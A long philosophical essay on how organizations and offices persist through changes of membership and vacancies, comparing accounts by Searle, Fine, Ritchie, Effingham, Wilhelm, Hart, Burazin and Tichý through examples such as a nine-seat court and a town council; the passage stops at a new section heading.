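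Neither rescue explains why this year's bench belongs with the first one. If every collection of things has a sum, then the court's first nine judges and the current members of a chess club also have one. Hansson Wahlberg has to say what makes a later cabinet the counterpart of an earlier one. He mentions continuity between many of the ministers, the same person being prime minister or president, and a reshuffle with no election in between, and adds that the exact conditions may differ between countries. But an election can leave every minister in place and still produce a new government, so the answer depends on constitutional practice, not on which people there are. A court whose whole bench changes over a weekend has no continuity of members, though he allows in a note that institutional objects may not need it.

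### Corporations and freestanding Y terms

A court has judges one can point to, but the philosophers Barry Smith and Amie Thomasson objected that some institutional things have no physical X at all. Smith's example was money that exists only as a record in a bank's computers. The money isn't physically inside the computer, and no notes or coins need correspond to it. Thomasson's examples included laws and corporations. A corporation can outlast its buildings, staff and shareholders, so it does not seem to be any of these.

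Lee's crop-dusting company is a good test of Searle's original formula. The obvious human candidate for X is Lee, but he cannot be the company if, as the Privy Council held, it employed him.

Hindriks has tried to place corporations in the physical world by saying that a corporation is located at its designated office. Hansson Wahlberg answers that having an address doesn't make something physical, since people have postal addresses too, and the person at a given address may be dead or invented by a fraudster.

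In 2005 Searle accepted the objection. He allowed rules that create a Y without an X that counts as Y, and he adopted Smith's name for these cases, "free-standing Y terms". Under the laws of a state such as California, he wrote, people can construct a corporation "out of thin air" by a kind of declaration. They need a mailing address and a list of officers and stockholders, but no physical object has to be the corporation.

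It is unclear how much Searle gave up. By 2010 he was writing that the corporation is an entity that has the status function, and also that it is what people call "fictitious". If the entity exists, Searle has added something to the world besides people and how they treat one another, and if it doesn't, the status belongs to nothing.

Someone who holds that there are only people can treat talk of the corporation as shorthand, which is a better answer than Searle's. To say that a company owes a bank a million pounds is to say that the directors must arrange payment out of certain funds, that the bank may have certain property seized if they do not, and that the shareholders need not pay out of their own pockets. Each clause is about what some people may or must do. Maitland's point about executors rests on similar reasoning.

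The shorthand works well while the company has directors. But as the philosopher Julian Cole has pointed out, a particular corporation can exist without any members. The clause about directors then refers to nobody, and it has to be changed to refer to whoever is next appointed a director of this company. The sentence that was supposed to replace mention of the company therefore mentions it again.

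### Organizations as their members

Other philosophers, without using Searle's formula, say that an organization is its members, taken together in some suitable way. Such an account should explain whether the nine-seat court still exists once all its original judges have gone, and how two committees can have the same members.

Suppose a town's seven councillors also make up its licensing board, by separate appointments. The board refuses a pub a licence, which the council has not done and has no power to do. The town could also abolish the board and keep the council, so there seem to be two bodies.

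In *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups With a Look Toward Corporate Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Costigan (2023) begins with a simple version that he says nobody holds, on which an organization is the set of its current members. A set cannot change its members, and sets with the same members are one set. On this account, the first court ended when its first judge retired, and the council and the licensing board are one organization because they have the same members. Costigan's example is a swimming team and a water polo team that have the same members but train for different sports and compete against different opponents.

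#### Members as parts

Katherine Hawley argued in 2017 that the members of a committee are literally parts of it. Lasagni counts her among the philosophers who think a group lasts only as long as its members stay the same. On that view, replacing one editor would give a journal a new editorial board. The claim that members are parts does not imply this, since a table's legs are parts of it and the table can survive getting a new one. In *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, Hanschmann defends the view that groups such as families and rock bands are composite wholes and that what constitutes them can vary.

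If a whole can change its parts, the nine-seat court can survive the replacement of all nine judges. But a whole that can do this is not those nine judges, and the argument about the two sums shows that it is not their sum either, so anyone who wanted nothing beyond the judges has to accept something more. For the two committees, the question is whether the same parts always make the same whole. If they do, the town has one body, which has both refused a licence and not refused one. If they don't, the same seven people make up two wholes, and the town contains two objects in addition to those people. Some philosophers similarly say that a statue and its clay are two things made of the same matter.

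Parthood also extends to things that are not members. If Adams is part of the court, her left thumb seems to be too. Hansson Wahlberg sees nothing absurd in David Cameron's thumb being part of the government, but he says it is not a member, because members have to be agents.

#### Effingham's timed lists

Nikk Effingham keeps sets but chooses a more complicated one. On his account, as Lasagni summarizes it, a group is a set of ordered pairs, each of which puts a time together with the set of people who are members then. The nine-seat court would look like this:

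{⟨year 1, {Adams, Baker, …}⟩, ⟨year 4, {Baker, …, Jones}⟩, …, ⟨year 30, {…}⟩}

The elements of this set are the pairs, not people such as Adams, and the set can never gain or lose an element. Adams belongs to the court in year 1 but not in year 30, because her name is in the list for year 1 and missing from the list for year 30. Complete turnover is therefore no problem. The weekend when the court has no judges is paired with an empty list. Effingham finds it intuitive that a group stops existing when it has no members, and he sees no difficulty in its existing again when it gets some.

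The two committees are harder for this account, because if the council and the licensing board always have the same members, their timed lists match and they are the same set. Hansson Wahlberg reports Effingham's suggestion that someone who holds this view could accept the result and say that the two bodies only appear to be different. But Costigan describes a fuller version of the account, with a separate series of lists for each possible world, meaning each complete way that things might have gone. One of the councillors might have resigned from the licensing board alone. In a world where she did, the lists differ, so the council and the board are different sets.

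One objection is that the choice of set is arbitrary, because pairs with the members first and the time second would contain the same information. Effingham holds that sets of his sort are located where their members are, but Hansson Wahlberg sees no reason why the order of a pair should decide whether a set has a location.

I think the more serious limitation is that the lists record which benches belong to the same court without explaining why. One set contains the court's benches from years 1 to 30. Another contains its benches up to year 15 and some other court's benches after that. Both sets exist, but only the first is the court. The judges of year 30 belong in the first set because they got their seats in the right way, and a list of names and dates doesn't include what the right way is. Effingham could fairly reply that he was trying to explain what sort of thing a group is, not which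 changes it can survive.

#### Wilhelm's stages and pluralities

*The Stage Theory of Groups* (Wilhelm 2020) uses a fusion, or sum, where Effingham uses a set. A group-stage is some individuals at one time in one possible world, and a group is a fusion of group-stages. The nine-seat court is a fusion that includes the first bench in year 1 and the present bench in year 30, so it too survives complete turnover. The council and the licensing board share all their stages in the actual world, but they have different stages in a world where a councillor resigned from the board alone. The drawback is that the council's parts include stages from worlds that never came about, so someone who began by believing only in the seven councillors now has to believe in merely possible stages of the council as well.

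Despite its name, this account is closer to perdurance than to stage theory. In *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups*, Wilhelm calls the name unwise and develops an alternative that does resemble stage theory. On this newer account, a group is just some things at a time. Wilhelm calls such things a plurality and follows the logician George Boolos in holding that a plurality is nothing over and above its members. Believing in the judges is only believing in Adams, Baker and each of the others. Of all these accounts, this one adds the least to what exists.

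Wilhelm holds that groups are identical only if they have the same members at the same time. Today's bench is therefore not the first bench, or even yesterday's, and the court has lasted only in the sense that today's bench has suitable counterparts at earlier times. The council and the licensing board, which now have the same members, are one group on his view. It can still be true that the board might have lost a member while the council kept all seven, because "board" and "council" pick out different counterparts.

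Counterparts are less help in explaining the refusal of the licence. Only one group was in the room, and that group refused it. To explain why the council did not refuse it, one has to add that the seven people were acting as the licensing board, under the rules that give the board its powers. This is Searle's idea again. Seven people can have two statuses and use the powers of only one, just as one man can be both a taxpayer and a licensed driver.

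Vacancies are also awkward for this view. Wilhelm allows for groups with no members by assuming that there can be an empty plurality, which he admits is controversial. But if two courts have no judges at the same time, they have the same members, namely none, so by his condition for identity they are one group until one of them gains a judge.

### People with a status

The simplest version of the view combines Wilhelm's pluralities with Searle's statuses. Each judge acquires a status on appointment and loses it on retirement. When the nine current judges write "we held" about an earlier case, they mean that the people who had this status at the time made the ruling, and that by a rule everyone accepts, it binds those who have the status now. This handles complete turnover, whether gradual or sudden, and different committees with the same members, without sums of segments, merely possible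 councils or sets of lists.

The difficulty is specifying the status. In the earlier example, the legislature replaces the court with a new one bound by the old rulings, and we can suppose that the new court has the same powers. If the status is just the power to decide certain cases and bind later judges, the judges of both courts have it, and nothing distinguishes one lasting court from two courts in succession. If the status is that of being a judge of this court, the two situations differ, but only because the description of the status already mentions the court.

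A defender of the view can try to define the status by its origin, as the one people acquire by appointment under the statute of year 1. The new judges hold their seats under a later statute, so they have a different status and belong to a different court. This works without mentioning the court as a further object. But it makes the court's persistence depend on which statute created the seats and how people came to fill them, and even a complete list of the people would not include that information.

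## The view that an organization is a structure with places to fill

Some philosophers think a court consists of people in a structure, as a table consists of pieces of wood joined in a certain way. Each of the nine judges has one vote, one of them presides, and each holds a seat that the founding statute created. A list of the judges leaves out this arrangement, but on this view the arrangement is part of what the court is, and the court can replace its judges much as a table can get a new leg.

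### Uzquiano's special committee

In 2004 the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano argued that the United States Supreme Court is not any set of justices. Part of his argument is the familiar point that a set cannot change its members, while the Court does.

Defenders of the view that the Court is a set of people can reply that "the Supreme Court" works like "the team in first place", which may refer to one team in May and another in June. On this revised view, "the Supreme Court" refers at any time to the set of people who are justices then. Dan López de Sa, in *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* (2007), identifies this as Uzquiano's target.

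Uzquiano imagines that the Senate appoints all the justices, and nobody else, to a special committee on judicial ethics. If "the Supreme Court" refers to the set of justices and "the committee" refers to the set of its members, then the Court is the committee, because the two sets are the same. But the Senate could dissolve the committee and leave the Court as it was, and the committee has no power to hear appeals. By Leibniz's Law they are two things, as the town council and its licensing board seemed to be. Uzquiano concludes that the Court is a group, which has members at particular times and, unlike a set, can gain and lose them.

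López de Sa replies in *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* that the same reasoning produces a puzzle about a single person. Suppose that the chief justice also chairs the special committee, but could give up the chair and remain chief justice. We say that one man holds two posts, not that the chief justice and the chair are two beings. López de Sa sees no reason to treat the nine justices differently.

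His parallel also works in reverse. The president has been commander-in-chief since 1789, but no one person has held that role the whole time. We can read the claim about the president as shorthand for a remark about each president in turn, and read "the Court has sat since 1790" the same way. Or we can take both sentences at face value and conclude that the presidency, like the Court, persists. The parallel is a reason to treat courts and offices alike, but it doesn't settle how to treat them. Uzquiano may have changed sides, since Pagano (2023) lists his 2018 work with the minority who hold that a group is many things, and lists Katherine Ritchie and Kit Fine with the majority who hold that it is one.

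### Nodes and the people who fill them

In Ritchie's account, organized groups such as committees, teams and bands each have a structure, which is a network of relations among positions called nodes. The relations determine what each node is for. A baseball pitcher, for instance, is the player who throws to the opposing batter. There can also be restrictions on who may fill a node, such as a rule that only a qualified lawyer may be a judge.

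As Lasagni explains Ritchie's account, a group is one particular realization of a structure, with certain people in its nodes standing in the required relations to one another. Ritchie does not identify the group with the structure itself, because many different baseball teams have the same positions.

On this view, an organization can easily survive complete turnover. The requirements for a seat on the nine-seat court do not mention Judge Adams. When she retires and Jones takes her seat, he has the same vote and the same relations to the other eight judges. Every seat can be refilled this way in turn. Because the explanation does not rely on the old and new courts having members in common, it should not matter whether this takes twenty-seven years or a weekend.

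The view also covers offices with a single holder, if an office is treated as a node in a larger structure. A bishop has clergy below him and an archbishop above him, and a new bishop enters all these relations at once. When Alexander III ruled that a letter to "the abbot" reached the next abbot, he in effect treated it as addressed to a node. The dignity that the glossators said never dies could be the node itself.

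Two different courts can have the same structure, however, just as two baseball teams can. This happens when the legislature replaces a court with a new one that has the same powers and rules. In 2013 Ritchie added a condition of continuity, under which a group lasts only while the people in its nodes "continue to bear the functional relations" that its structure requires. If the old court closes at midnight and the new one opens at the same moment with the same nine judges, the condition is met, although there have been two courts. If nine judges retire and their successors take their oaths after the weekend, the condition is not met, although hardly anyone would say that the court had ended.

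Ritchie has since suggested that a group's causal origin plausibly matters to whether it persists. That would help tell the two courts apart, because separate statutes created them. But a court's origin is part of its history, and a diagram of its seats would not show it.

### Fine's two kinds of embodiment

Fine, a philosopher at New York University, explains in more detail how a thing can include both people and an arrangement of them. In *The Identity of Social Groups* (2020), he argues that groups are the same general kind of thing as tables and trees. His argument draws on a theory from his 1999 paper *Things and Their Parts*, which he introduced as "the merest sketch" (Corazzon, *Annotated bibliography of Kit Fine*).

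Fine describes three ways of making one thing out of others. The simplest is to add them together, which gives a sum. John and Mary form a sum even if they have never met.

Rigid embodiment combines some things with a relation that holds between them. A married couple consists of John and Mary in the relation of being married. If the things are a, b and c and the relation is R, Fine writes the result as a, b, c/R. The theory includes a postulate about when such a thing exists and another about when two of them are identical:

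- a, b, c/R exists at a time exactly when R holds of a, b and c at that time.
- a, b, c/R and d, e, f/S are identical exactly when a is d, b is e, c is f, and R is S.

The postulate about existence implies that the couple begins at the wedding and ends with a divorce, although John and Mary exist before and after. The postulate about identity implies that if Mary dies and John marries Anne, John and Anne are a new couple.

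Variable embodiment produces something that can consist of different things at different times. It starts from a principle, F, which picks out an object at each time. Fine calls that object a manifestation and writes the lasting thing as /F/. A family has John and Mary as its manifestation at first (in the form of a rigid embodiment), and John, Mary and their daughter Sue later. The corresponding postulates are:

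- /F/ exists at a time exactly when F picks out something at that time.
- /F/ and /G/ are identical exactly when F and G are the same principle.

### The nine-seat court at three dates

Let J be the relation in which nine people stand when they hold the court's nine seats, with one vote each and a shared power to decide cases. At three dates, the court's principle F picks out the following:

- In year 1, the manifestation M₁ is Adams, Baker and the other seven original judges/J.
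- In year 4, the manifestation M₄ is Jones, Baker and the same other seven/J.
- In year 30, the manifestation M₃₀ is nine people/J, none of whom was on the bench in year 1.

In year 1, J holds of Adams and her eight colleagues, so M₁ exists. When Adams retires, J no longer holds of those nine, so M₁ stops existing, although all nine people may still be alive. When Jones takes Adams's seat, M₄ begins to exist. It is not M₁, because it contains Jones instead of Adams. By year 30, M₁ and M₄ have both stopped existing, and M₃₀ exists.

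The court is /F/. It existed in year 1 because F picked out M₁, in year 4 because F picked out M₄, and it exists in year 30 because F picks out M₃₀. It is the same court throughout because one principle picks out all three, so the complete turnover between year 1 and year 30 needs no special treatment.

Fine can accept Hansson Wahlberg's argument that a government is not identical with the sum of its ministers before one of them dies or with the sum afterwards. On Fine's view, the court is also not identical with M₁ or M₄, because they are its manifestations. Hansson Wahlberg objected that a variable embodiment could not serve as the X in Searle's formula, because its principle is partly conceptual. Fine replies in a footnote that he is using variable embodiments for another purpose. He takes the embodiment to be the court, so he doesn't need an object that people count as the court.

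Uzquiano's committee also fits this account. The nine justices stand in one relation as the Court and in another as the committee, so there are two rigid embodiments even though the people are the same. If the Senate dissolves the committee, the second relation stops holding and the first still holds.

The theory also gives a reason why some members can act for the whole. Fine suggests that a country declares war when its leader does, and that a company declares bankruptcy when its chief financial officer does. The leader can act for the country because of the position they hold in its structure, whereas a mere sum of people and land would give no reason to pick out one person. Similarly, the court made the footpath ruling in year 1 because enough of the judges who then held its seats voted for it. Today's judges can write "we held" because theirs is the court that made that ruling.

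### Where a college is when its fellows are away

All Souls College in Oxford consists at least partly of its fellows. If they all go on holiday to Corsica, the college stays on the High Street, and no part of it goes with them. Fine raises this as a problem for his own theory, in which a rigid embodiment is where its component things are and a variable embodiment is where its current manifestation is. Together these rules imply that All Souls is partly in Corsica.

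Fine solves the problem by allowing parts to contribute to a whole in different ways. The college building is a spatial part, so the college is where the building is. The fellows are at most temporal parts, which belong to the college as something that exists in time but don't affect where it is. (Fine does not use "temporal parts" in the perdurantist sense.)

Which parts of a group are spatial depends on the kind of group, but a group is always located wherever its spatial parts are. If a football team goes to Corsica, the team is in Corsica, because its players are spatial parts of it. The Red Cross may consist of members and buildings and yet not be anywhere. Fine contrasts location with colour, for which there is no such general rule. A grapefruit gets its colour from its flesh, a house from its exterior and a ballpoint pen from its ink.

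The nine-seat court is harder to locate than a college. If the judges go on holiday, the court stays where it was. But if they travel to another town to hear a case, it seems natural to say that the court is sitting there. The judges' status as parts must therefore vary. Fine's rules allow the principle to pick out a manifestation in which the judges are spatial parts on the days of the hearing, and another manifestation on other days. But this means choosing the manifestations to match what people would already say.

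Fine uses the same flexibility to explain how one word can seem to refer to very different things. Tourists visit France, and France is a charter member of the United Nations. Fine thinks that "France" refers to one structured whole with both a territory and a political body among its parts, and that visiting France just is going to its territory. Some philosophers have instead inferred that the word sometimes refers to the territory and sometimes to the political body. Likewise, "The court burned down one winter and overruled itself the next" could be about one thing, although only a building can burn down and only judges can overrule.

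### How people count groups

*Same people, different group* (Noyes, Keil, Ritchie and a colleague, 2023) reports six studies of whether people think of groups as structures with places to fill. In the first four, participants judged that the same people formed two groups if they were structured differently, with different roles and relations, even when the groups had the same purpose. For example, the same people playing chess together on Monday and on Tuesday could be two groups if they were organized differently each day.

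The fourth study compared clubs with tables. Participants also distinguished tables by how their parts fitted together, even when someone could easily take one table apart and build the other from the same pieces. Their judgments about both fit Fine's view that groups are of the same general nature as material things. In the fifth study, participants rated groups as existing in space and time, as concrete objects do. This is some evidence that ordinary people don't share Costigan's view that organized groups are abstract. In the sixth, participants judged the same person exemplary as a member of one group and blameworthy as a member of another group with the same members.

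These results support Uzquiano's intuition about his committee better than they support any account of persistence. The counting experiments vary the structure while the people stay the same, but persistence concerns cases like the nine-seat court, where the people change within the same structure. Someone could agree with the participants that the council and the licensing board are two groups and still think that each ends when its last original member leaves. The studies are also about how people think of groups, so they would be weaker evidence against a philosopher who believes that people are mistaken about what groups are.

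### Groups that need a particular member

The philosopher John Greenwood objected in 2019 that keeping the same structure does not always let a group survive a change of members, since some groups seem to need the people they have. In Hanschmann's example, if another musician took over everything Simon did in Simon & Garfunkel, the duo would have the same structure but arguably would not be Simon & Garfunkel. By contrast, the Chicago White Sox of 2005 were the same team as in 1906, although all the players were different.

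Lasagni replies on Ritchie's behalf with the example of the band Florence and the Machine. Its musicians have come and gone since 2007, and the drummer Christopher Hayden left in 2018, but the singer has always been Florence Welch. Most fans regard it as the same band despite these changes, but probably would not if she left. Lasagni explains this by a restriction on the singer's node. Ritchie had already allowed that, as a limiting case, a node might require a particular person. If the band's structure requires Welch in the singer's node, the band cannot survive without her.

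According to Lasagni, the restriction comes from whatever the structure depends on, which philosophers call its grounds. These may include a record contract, an agreement among the members, or the beliefs and habits of fans. The Beatles may have needed all four members for such reasons, and Lasagni suggests that the Italian party Forza Italia may have needed Silvio Berlusconi. *Quoniam abbas* is a clear example from canon law, where the wording of the pope's letter decided whether only one man could act on it.

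The letter settled the question before anyone died, but with a band, people may find out only after the singer has left. When AC/DC's singer, Bon Scott, died in 1980, the other members hired Brian Johnson and kept the name, and most people consider it the same band. If one band can survive losing its singer and another can't, Lasagni needs a way to tell which restrictions exist without relying on our judgments about which bands survived. A contract that names Welch would count as independent evidence. The feeling that the band "wouldn't be the same" without her is weaker evidence, since it may mean only that the songs would sound different.

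*De‐Fining Material Things* (2019) argues that Fine's theory cannot account for "nucleated wholes", which have some parts permanently and others only for a time. A rigid embodiment has its immediate parts timelessly, and a variable embodiment has only temporary material parts. The band Florence and the Machine would need both kinds of part, with Welch as a permanent part and the drummer as a replaceable one.

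Fine could answer that the band's principle picks out only line-ups that include Welch. He holds that a variable embodiment is by its nature manifested in the way its principle allows, so the band could not exist without her. She would still be a part of it in the same temporary way as the drummer, except that the band can never be without her. This may be enough for someone who wants to know only whether the band survives her departure. The problem rarely arises for courts and bishoprics, because their rules are meant to let other people take over.

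### How much a structure can change

If a group's structure makes it the group it is, then changing the structure should end the group. This seems wrong for many groups and offices. When the Supreme Court overturned *Humphrey's Executor* in 2026, it changed the relation between the president and the heads of independent agencies. If the presidency's relations to other nodes define it, then a new office replaced the old one that day, which nobody believes.

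In Hanschmann's main example, a club changes both its members and its structure. The imaginary Santa Barbara Bouldering Club begins in 2010 with three climbers, Bear, Ponyo and Gattsu. One of them chooses which rocks to climb, another decides how long to spend on each, and Gattsu picks a place for lunch. Gattsu dies in 2011, and in 2015 so many people join that the original jobs become pointless. Bear becomes president, Ponyo keeps the records, and the club gains a treasurer. In 2019 interest falls and the remaining members stop meeting. It seems to be one club from 2010 to 2019, although its membership and its jobs have both changed by the end. Hanschmann argues that the view of groups as realized structures cannot accommodate this.

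Fine doesn't require a group to keep its structure. He points out that companies absorb other companies and that countries change their system of government after revolutions. He also imagines a society called the Inconstants, whose policy is to reorganize itself radically every year, so that keeping the same structure would end it. His theory allows for this because F can pick out a manifestation with one relation this year and one with another relation next year. If the legislature added two seats to the nine-seat court, F could pick out eleven people in a new relation. Ritchie now also allows that groups can survive changes of structure, but doesn't fully explain which ones.

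On Lasagni's account, a group can survive any change that falls within its "flexibility margins", which depend on the grounds of its structure. Her example is a committee that chooses the winner of a competition by majority vote and then decides to require unanimity. If the committee's charter allows either method, or leaves the choice to the members, it is still the same committee after the switch. If the charter forbids unanimity and gives the members no power to amend it, the committee that requires unanimity is a different one. The committee can also survive electing a spokesperson, a role the charter doesn't mention, unless the election conflicts with some other ground, such as an outside body's authority over all appointments.

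Lasagni's account has a result that is hard to believe when a committee makes a switch its charter forbids. She says that the switch would probably bring sanctions, but on her view the committee that made it no longer exists to receive them. Perhaps the sanctions fall on the members. Even then, a contestant who lost the vote can complain that the committee set up by the charter chose the winner in a way the charter forbids. To make that complaint, the contestant has to assume that it was still the same committee after the switch.

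The Italian Parliament shows a different limit. Lasagni says that Parliament survived the cut in its seats because the change was compatible with the constitution. But the constitution had fixed the numbers at 630 deputies and 315 senators, and the constitutional law of October 2020 reduced them by amending it. The cut was compatible only with the amended text, and Parliament survived it because the text was changed by a recognized procedure.

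Lasagni sees that grounds can change, and calls this the transformation problem. She borrows the notion of anchors from the philosopher Brian Epstein, who uses the word for whatever makes certain facts the grounds of a structure. If members can amend a company's statute by unanimous decision, then the company stays the same after an amendment made in that way, but not after one that the anchors rule out. This handles Parliament well enough. It also makes persistence depend on whether people changed the structure, or the document that fixes it, in an accepted way, and no longer on the structure or document itself. Where there is no accepted way, as when a family's habits shift over the years, Lasagni leaves the question open.

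### What Fine's principle leaves out

Fine's theory can describe every case in this section, and its postulates fit whatever we decide about each one, because he doesn't say what the principle F is. We can say that F picks out any bench we decide belongs to the court. If we decide that the bouldering club ended in 2015, we can say that its F picks out nothing afterwards, and if we decide that it lasted until 2019, we can choose an F that keeps picking something out until then.

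Effingham's timed lists had a similar weakness, since some of them join this court's early benches to another court's later ones. If any principle is allowed, some principle G also joins those benches, and /G/ exists as much as /F/. The postulates apply equally to both, so something else has to make F, rather than G, the principle of the nine-seat court.

Fine has an advantage over Effingham if F is a rule and not just a record of which bench goes with which date. A rule can explain why a bench belongs to the court, and it can apply to judges not yet appointed. For the nine-seat court, the rule might be "the people who now hold its seats by valid appointment, in the relation the rules require". This excludes the other court's judges and nine retired judges who meet on their own. Fine's way of drawing structures allows an empty node, as in a single-parent family, but it is less clear what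 manifestation F would pick out if every seat were empty.

The rule is also circular, because it mentions "its seats", meaning the seats of this court. The attempt to define the court by the status of being one of its judges was circular in the same way. Fine addresses this circularity with the example of a university department whose by-laws limit every committee to a year unless the department consents to its continuing. If the department sets up a grievance committee and a majority of the department votes a year later to keep it, they are consenting to the continued existence of that very committee. The principle that picks out the committee in its second year therefore has to mention the committee.

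In mathematics, this would be like defining a set as the one whose only member is itself. Fine notes that people usually accept such definitions only if they think the set already exists. He suggests that groups are easier, because the committee comes into the definition only as something people have in mind when they consent. It is behind "a mental barrier, so to speak", and people can think about it even if it does not yet fully exist. If this works, it also helps Searle's followers, who could define a status partly by people's thoughts about a court without granting that the court exists in addition to the people.

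But it matters which committee the members mean. Suppose the department abolishes its grievance committee in June and sets up another with the same name and members in September. When the members vote next year that "the grievance committee" should continue, they mean the September committee, presumably because of what the department did in June and September, perhaps as its minutes record it. If so, the organization's own decisions might provide the principle that Fine leaves unspecified.

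## The view that an office is made by rules and can stand empty

If the principle that picks out a court's judges is a rule, the rule may matter more than the judges. On several accounts, an office exists because people accept certain rules about it, and it can continue to exist while nobody holds it. A vacancy is a good test of these accounts because the rules remain when the office has no holder.

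### King Rex and his son

In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic argument that successions depend on rules. He was attacking the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin's theory that every society with law has a sovereign, a person or body whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody else. In this theory, laws are the sovereign's general orders, backed by threats.

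Hart imagines a country whose king, Rex, has reigned for a long time. People generally do what he orders, each out of habit, as each of a town's drinkers might go to the tavern on Saturday nights. None of the subjects needs to think it is right to obey him.

Then Rex dies, and his son, Rex II, issues his first order. Nobody has a habit of obeying Rex II yet, so on Austin's theory he is not sovereign and his order is not law. The country would have no lawmaker until people had obeyed the son for some time. Hart accepts that this occasionally happens in troubled times. But in an ordinary monarchy the son can make law as soon as his father dies. Even if the son died just after giving his first order, before anyone could obey it, the order could still be law.

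Hart argues that a habit of obeying a king, Rex, can't give his son a right to make law, or even make it likely that people will obey the son. Both depend on a rule that people accepted while Rex was alive, for instance that the eldest living descendant of a certain ancestor may make law. Under that rule, Rex was only the person who fitted the description at the time, and when he dies, his son fits it.

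Hart also explains what accepting a rule involves. If some friends go to the cinema every Saturday out of habit, nobody blames the one who stays at home. But if a congregation has a rule that men take off their hats in church, the others criticize a man who keeps his on and regard his lapse as a good reason to do so. At least some of them must also treat the practice as a standard for the whole group, which Hart calls the internal aspect of rules. He thinks that in a modern state it is mostly judges and other officials who treat rules this way, while many citizens obey the laws with little idea where they come from.

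The same kind of rule explains why laws stay in force after their makers die. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act of 1735 for telling fortunes, although nobody alive was in the habit of obeying George II. The Act was still law because the rule that English courts accepted in 1944 covered laws made by past legislators as well as present ones. The nine-seat court's footpath ruling still binds people in year 30 for the same reason.

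Thomas Hobbes tried to explain the force of old laws without such rules. He thought that an old law owes its force to the present sovereign, who could stop the courts from enforcing it and chooses not to. Hart replies that courts treat a Victorian statute as law if Parliament never repealed it, but not if Parliament repealed it under Edward VII. They decide this by looking at what past Parliaments did, not at what the present sovereign silently wishes, so they need a rule that makes those past acts count.

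Another way to defend Austin is to say that people have a habit of obeying the king, whoever he is, so the habit carries over from Rex to his son. Course notes from Pomona College credit this suggestion to two students, who said that people obey the "artificial" person of the office. This resembles what Plowden's lawyers said about the king's body politic. The teacher thinks such replies end up supporting Hart, which seems right, because anyone who obeys "the king" needs a way to tell who the king is, and that takes a rule of succession.

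Hart's argument shows that successions need rules, but it does not show that an office is a thing in its own right. He writes of successors in "the office of legislator", but his rule is only about descendants and their orders, and would work as well without the word "office". Rex's throne is also never empty, because his son qualifies the moment Rex dies. The harder case is a rule that requires an election, an appointment or an oath before there is a new holder, because such a rule can be in force when nobody satisfies it.

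### Offices as powers that norms create

In *Legal office*, the legal theorist Burazin (2023) holds that norms, meaning binding rules, create offices, and that an office consists of the powers those rules give to whoever occupies it. A legislature consists of powers to make, change and repeal laws, and a judiciary of powers to identify and apply them.

Burazin follows the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen in distinguishing two ways a norm can assign an office. It can name the holder directly, as in "A shall be the head of state", but this makes no provision for successors. It can instead provide for them by requiring some act, such as an election, that selects a holder. Alexander III made much the same distinction in *Quoniam abbas* between a letter addressed to a man by name and one addressed to "the abbot".

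People who hold offices make norms, and other norms created those offices. A statute creates the office of tax inspector, and a constitution creates the legislature that passed the statute. The makers of the first constitution therefore held an office that no earlier law had created. Kelsen thought officials must presuppose a basic norm that gave those people their authority, and Hart thought the practice of courts and officials was enough. Burazin relies on the citizens, who recognize certain people as their constitution-makers and so indirectly recognize the offices these people set up.

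Katz holds that offices can always be vacant because they are separable from their holders. Burazin disagrees in two cases. The office of first constitution-maker cannot be vacant, because it begins when citizens recognize particular people in that role, and its only power ends once they issue the constitution. A legislature must have members at the start. If nobody had ever taken the seats, he argues, only a proposal for a legislature would have existed. Once it has been working, it can lose every member and still exist, as long as there is still a norm for choosing new ones.

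The need for a first holder is convincing for a whole legal system, since a constitution that nobody ever acted on would be only a document, but it is less convincing for a single post under a working government. American electors chose George Washington early in 1789, and he took the oath on April 30. On Burazin's account, the presidency did not exist between those dates, although the electors had chosen Washington for something. Burazin could answer that they were filling an intended office, since he says that norms create the concept of an office before anyone uses its powers. But if a legislature adds a tenth seat to the nine-seat court and takes a year to fill it, most people would say that the new seat is vacant, not that it does not exist yet.

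### Offices as functions

Some logicians have a more abstract account of offices, which the Czech logician Pavel Tichý developed in his Transparent Intensional Logic. He wanted to explain what phrases such as "the president of Slovakia" mean, given that they refer to different people at different times and sometimes to nobody. He proposed that such a phrase stands for an office, and that an office is a kind of function.

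A function takes an input and returns at most one output. As Duží and Číhalová (2024), in *Knowing who occupies an office*, set it out, the function for an office first takes a possible world. It returns a chronology, which is a second function from times to individuals. Putting the two steps together gives:

president(w, t) = the person, if any, who is president in world w at time t

In the actual world in March 2024, the value was Zuzana Čaputová. In a world where she had lost the election, it would have been somebody else. The functions are partial, which means they need not return a value for every input, just as division returns nothing when the divisor is zero. While an office is vacant, its function has no value but remains the same function.

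Duží and Číhalová distinguish offices by how their holders can vary. The holder of the Slovak presidency changes. "The Wimbledon 2023 women's singles winner" is also an office in their sense. It had no occupant until Markéta Vondroušová won the final, and she will occupy it forever, although Ons Jabeur might have won instead. "The divorced bachelor" has no occupant in any possible world at any time. They connect the difference between the presidency and the Wimbledon title to the logician Arthur Prior's two senses of "the", one for the only such person now and one for the only such person ever. A papal letter to "the abbot" uses the first sense, and a letter to "the first abbot of this house" would use the second. Burazin's first constitution-maker resembles the Wimbledon winner, since nobody can succeed to either position.

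The account also separates claims about whoever holds an office from claims about the office itself, a distinction drawn in *Two Cases of Deduction with Non-referring Descriptions* (2025). "The president is tired" is normally about a person, while "the president serves for five years" is normally about the post, and only the second can be true during a vacancy. Kosterec (2024), in *Nontrivial Existence in Transparent Intensional Logic*, applies the same distinction to existence. "The president exists" means that somebody holds the office, whereas "the office of president exists" can be true even when nobody does.

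### Positions in databases

Job databases need to include vacant posts because employers advertise them, so applied ontologists, who write formal vocabularies for such databases, have to decide what a vacant post is. *The Human Capital Ontology* (2025) defines a position as a set of duties and responsibilities, and classes it as information that directs somebody to do something, as a recipe does. In its example, a man called John reads an online advertisement for a vacant senior post at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The post's duties already exist, and John can read them. If he takes the job and later leaves, the post becomes vacant again, "assuming that CBP retains the position".

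Other researchers in this field had treated a role as a relation, for example between a school and a teacher. But a relation needs both parties, so it disappears when the teacher leaves. Some of them now treat a role as a specification, but worry that a specification alone is not enough. If somebody writes to a president without knowing that she resigned last week, the letter is still validly delivered, and the next president can answer it. To explain this, they add a virtual player, an occupant with no properties that fills the role until a real one arrives. This is much like the dignity that, according to the glossators, kept the pope's commission between one abbot and the next. As with the abbot, a rule would explain the case equally well. It would let someone in the president's office take in the letter and entitle the next president to open it.

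### A board with no members

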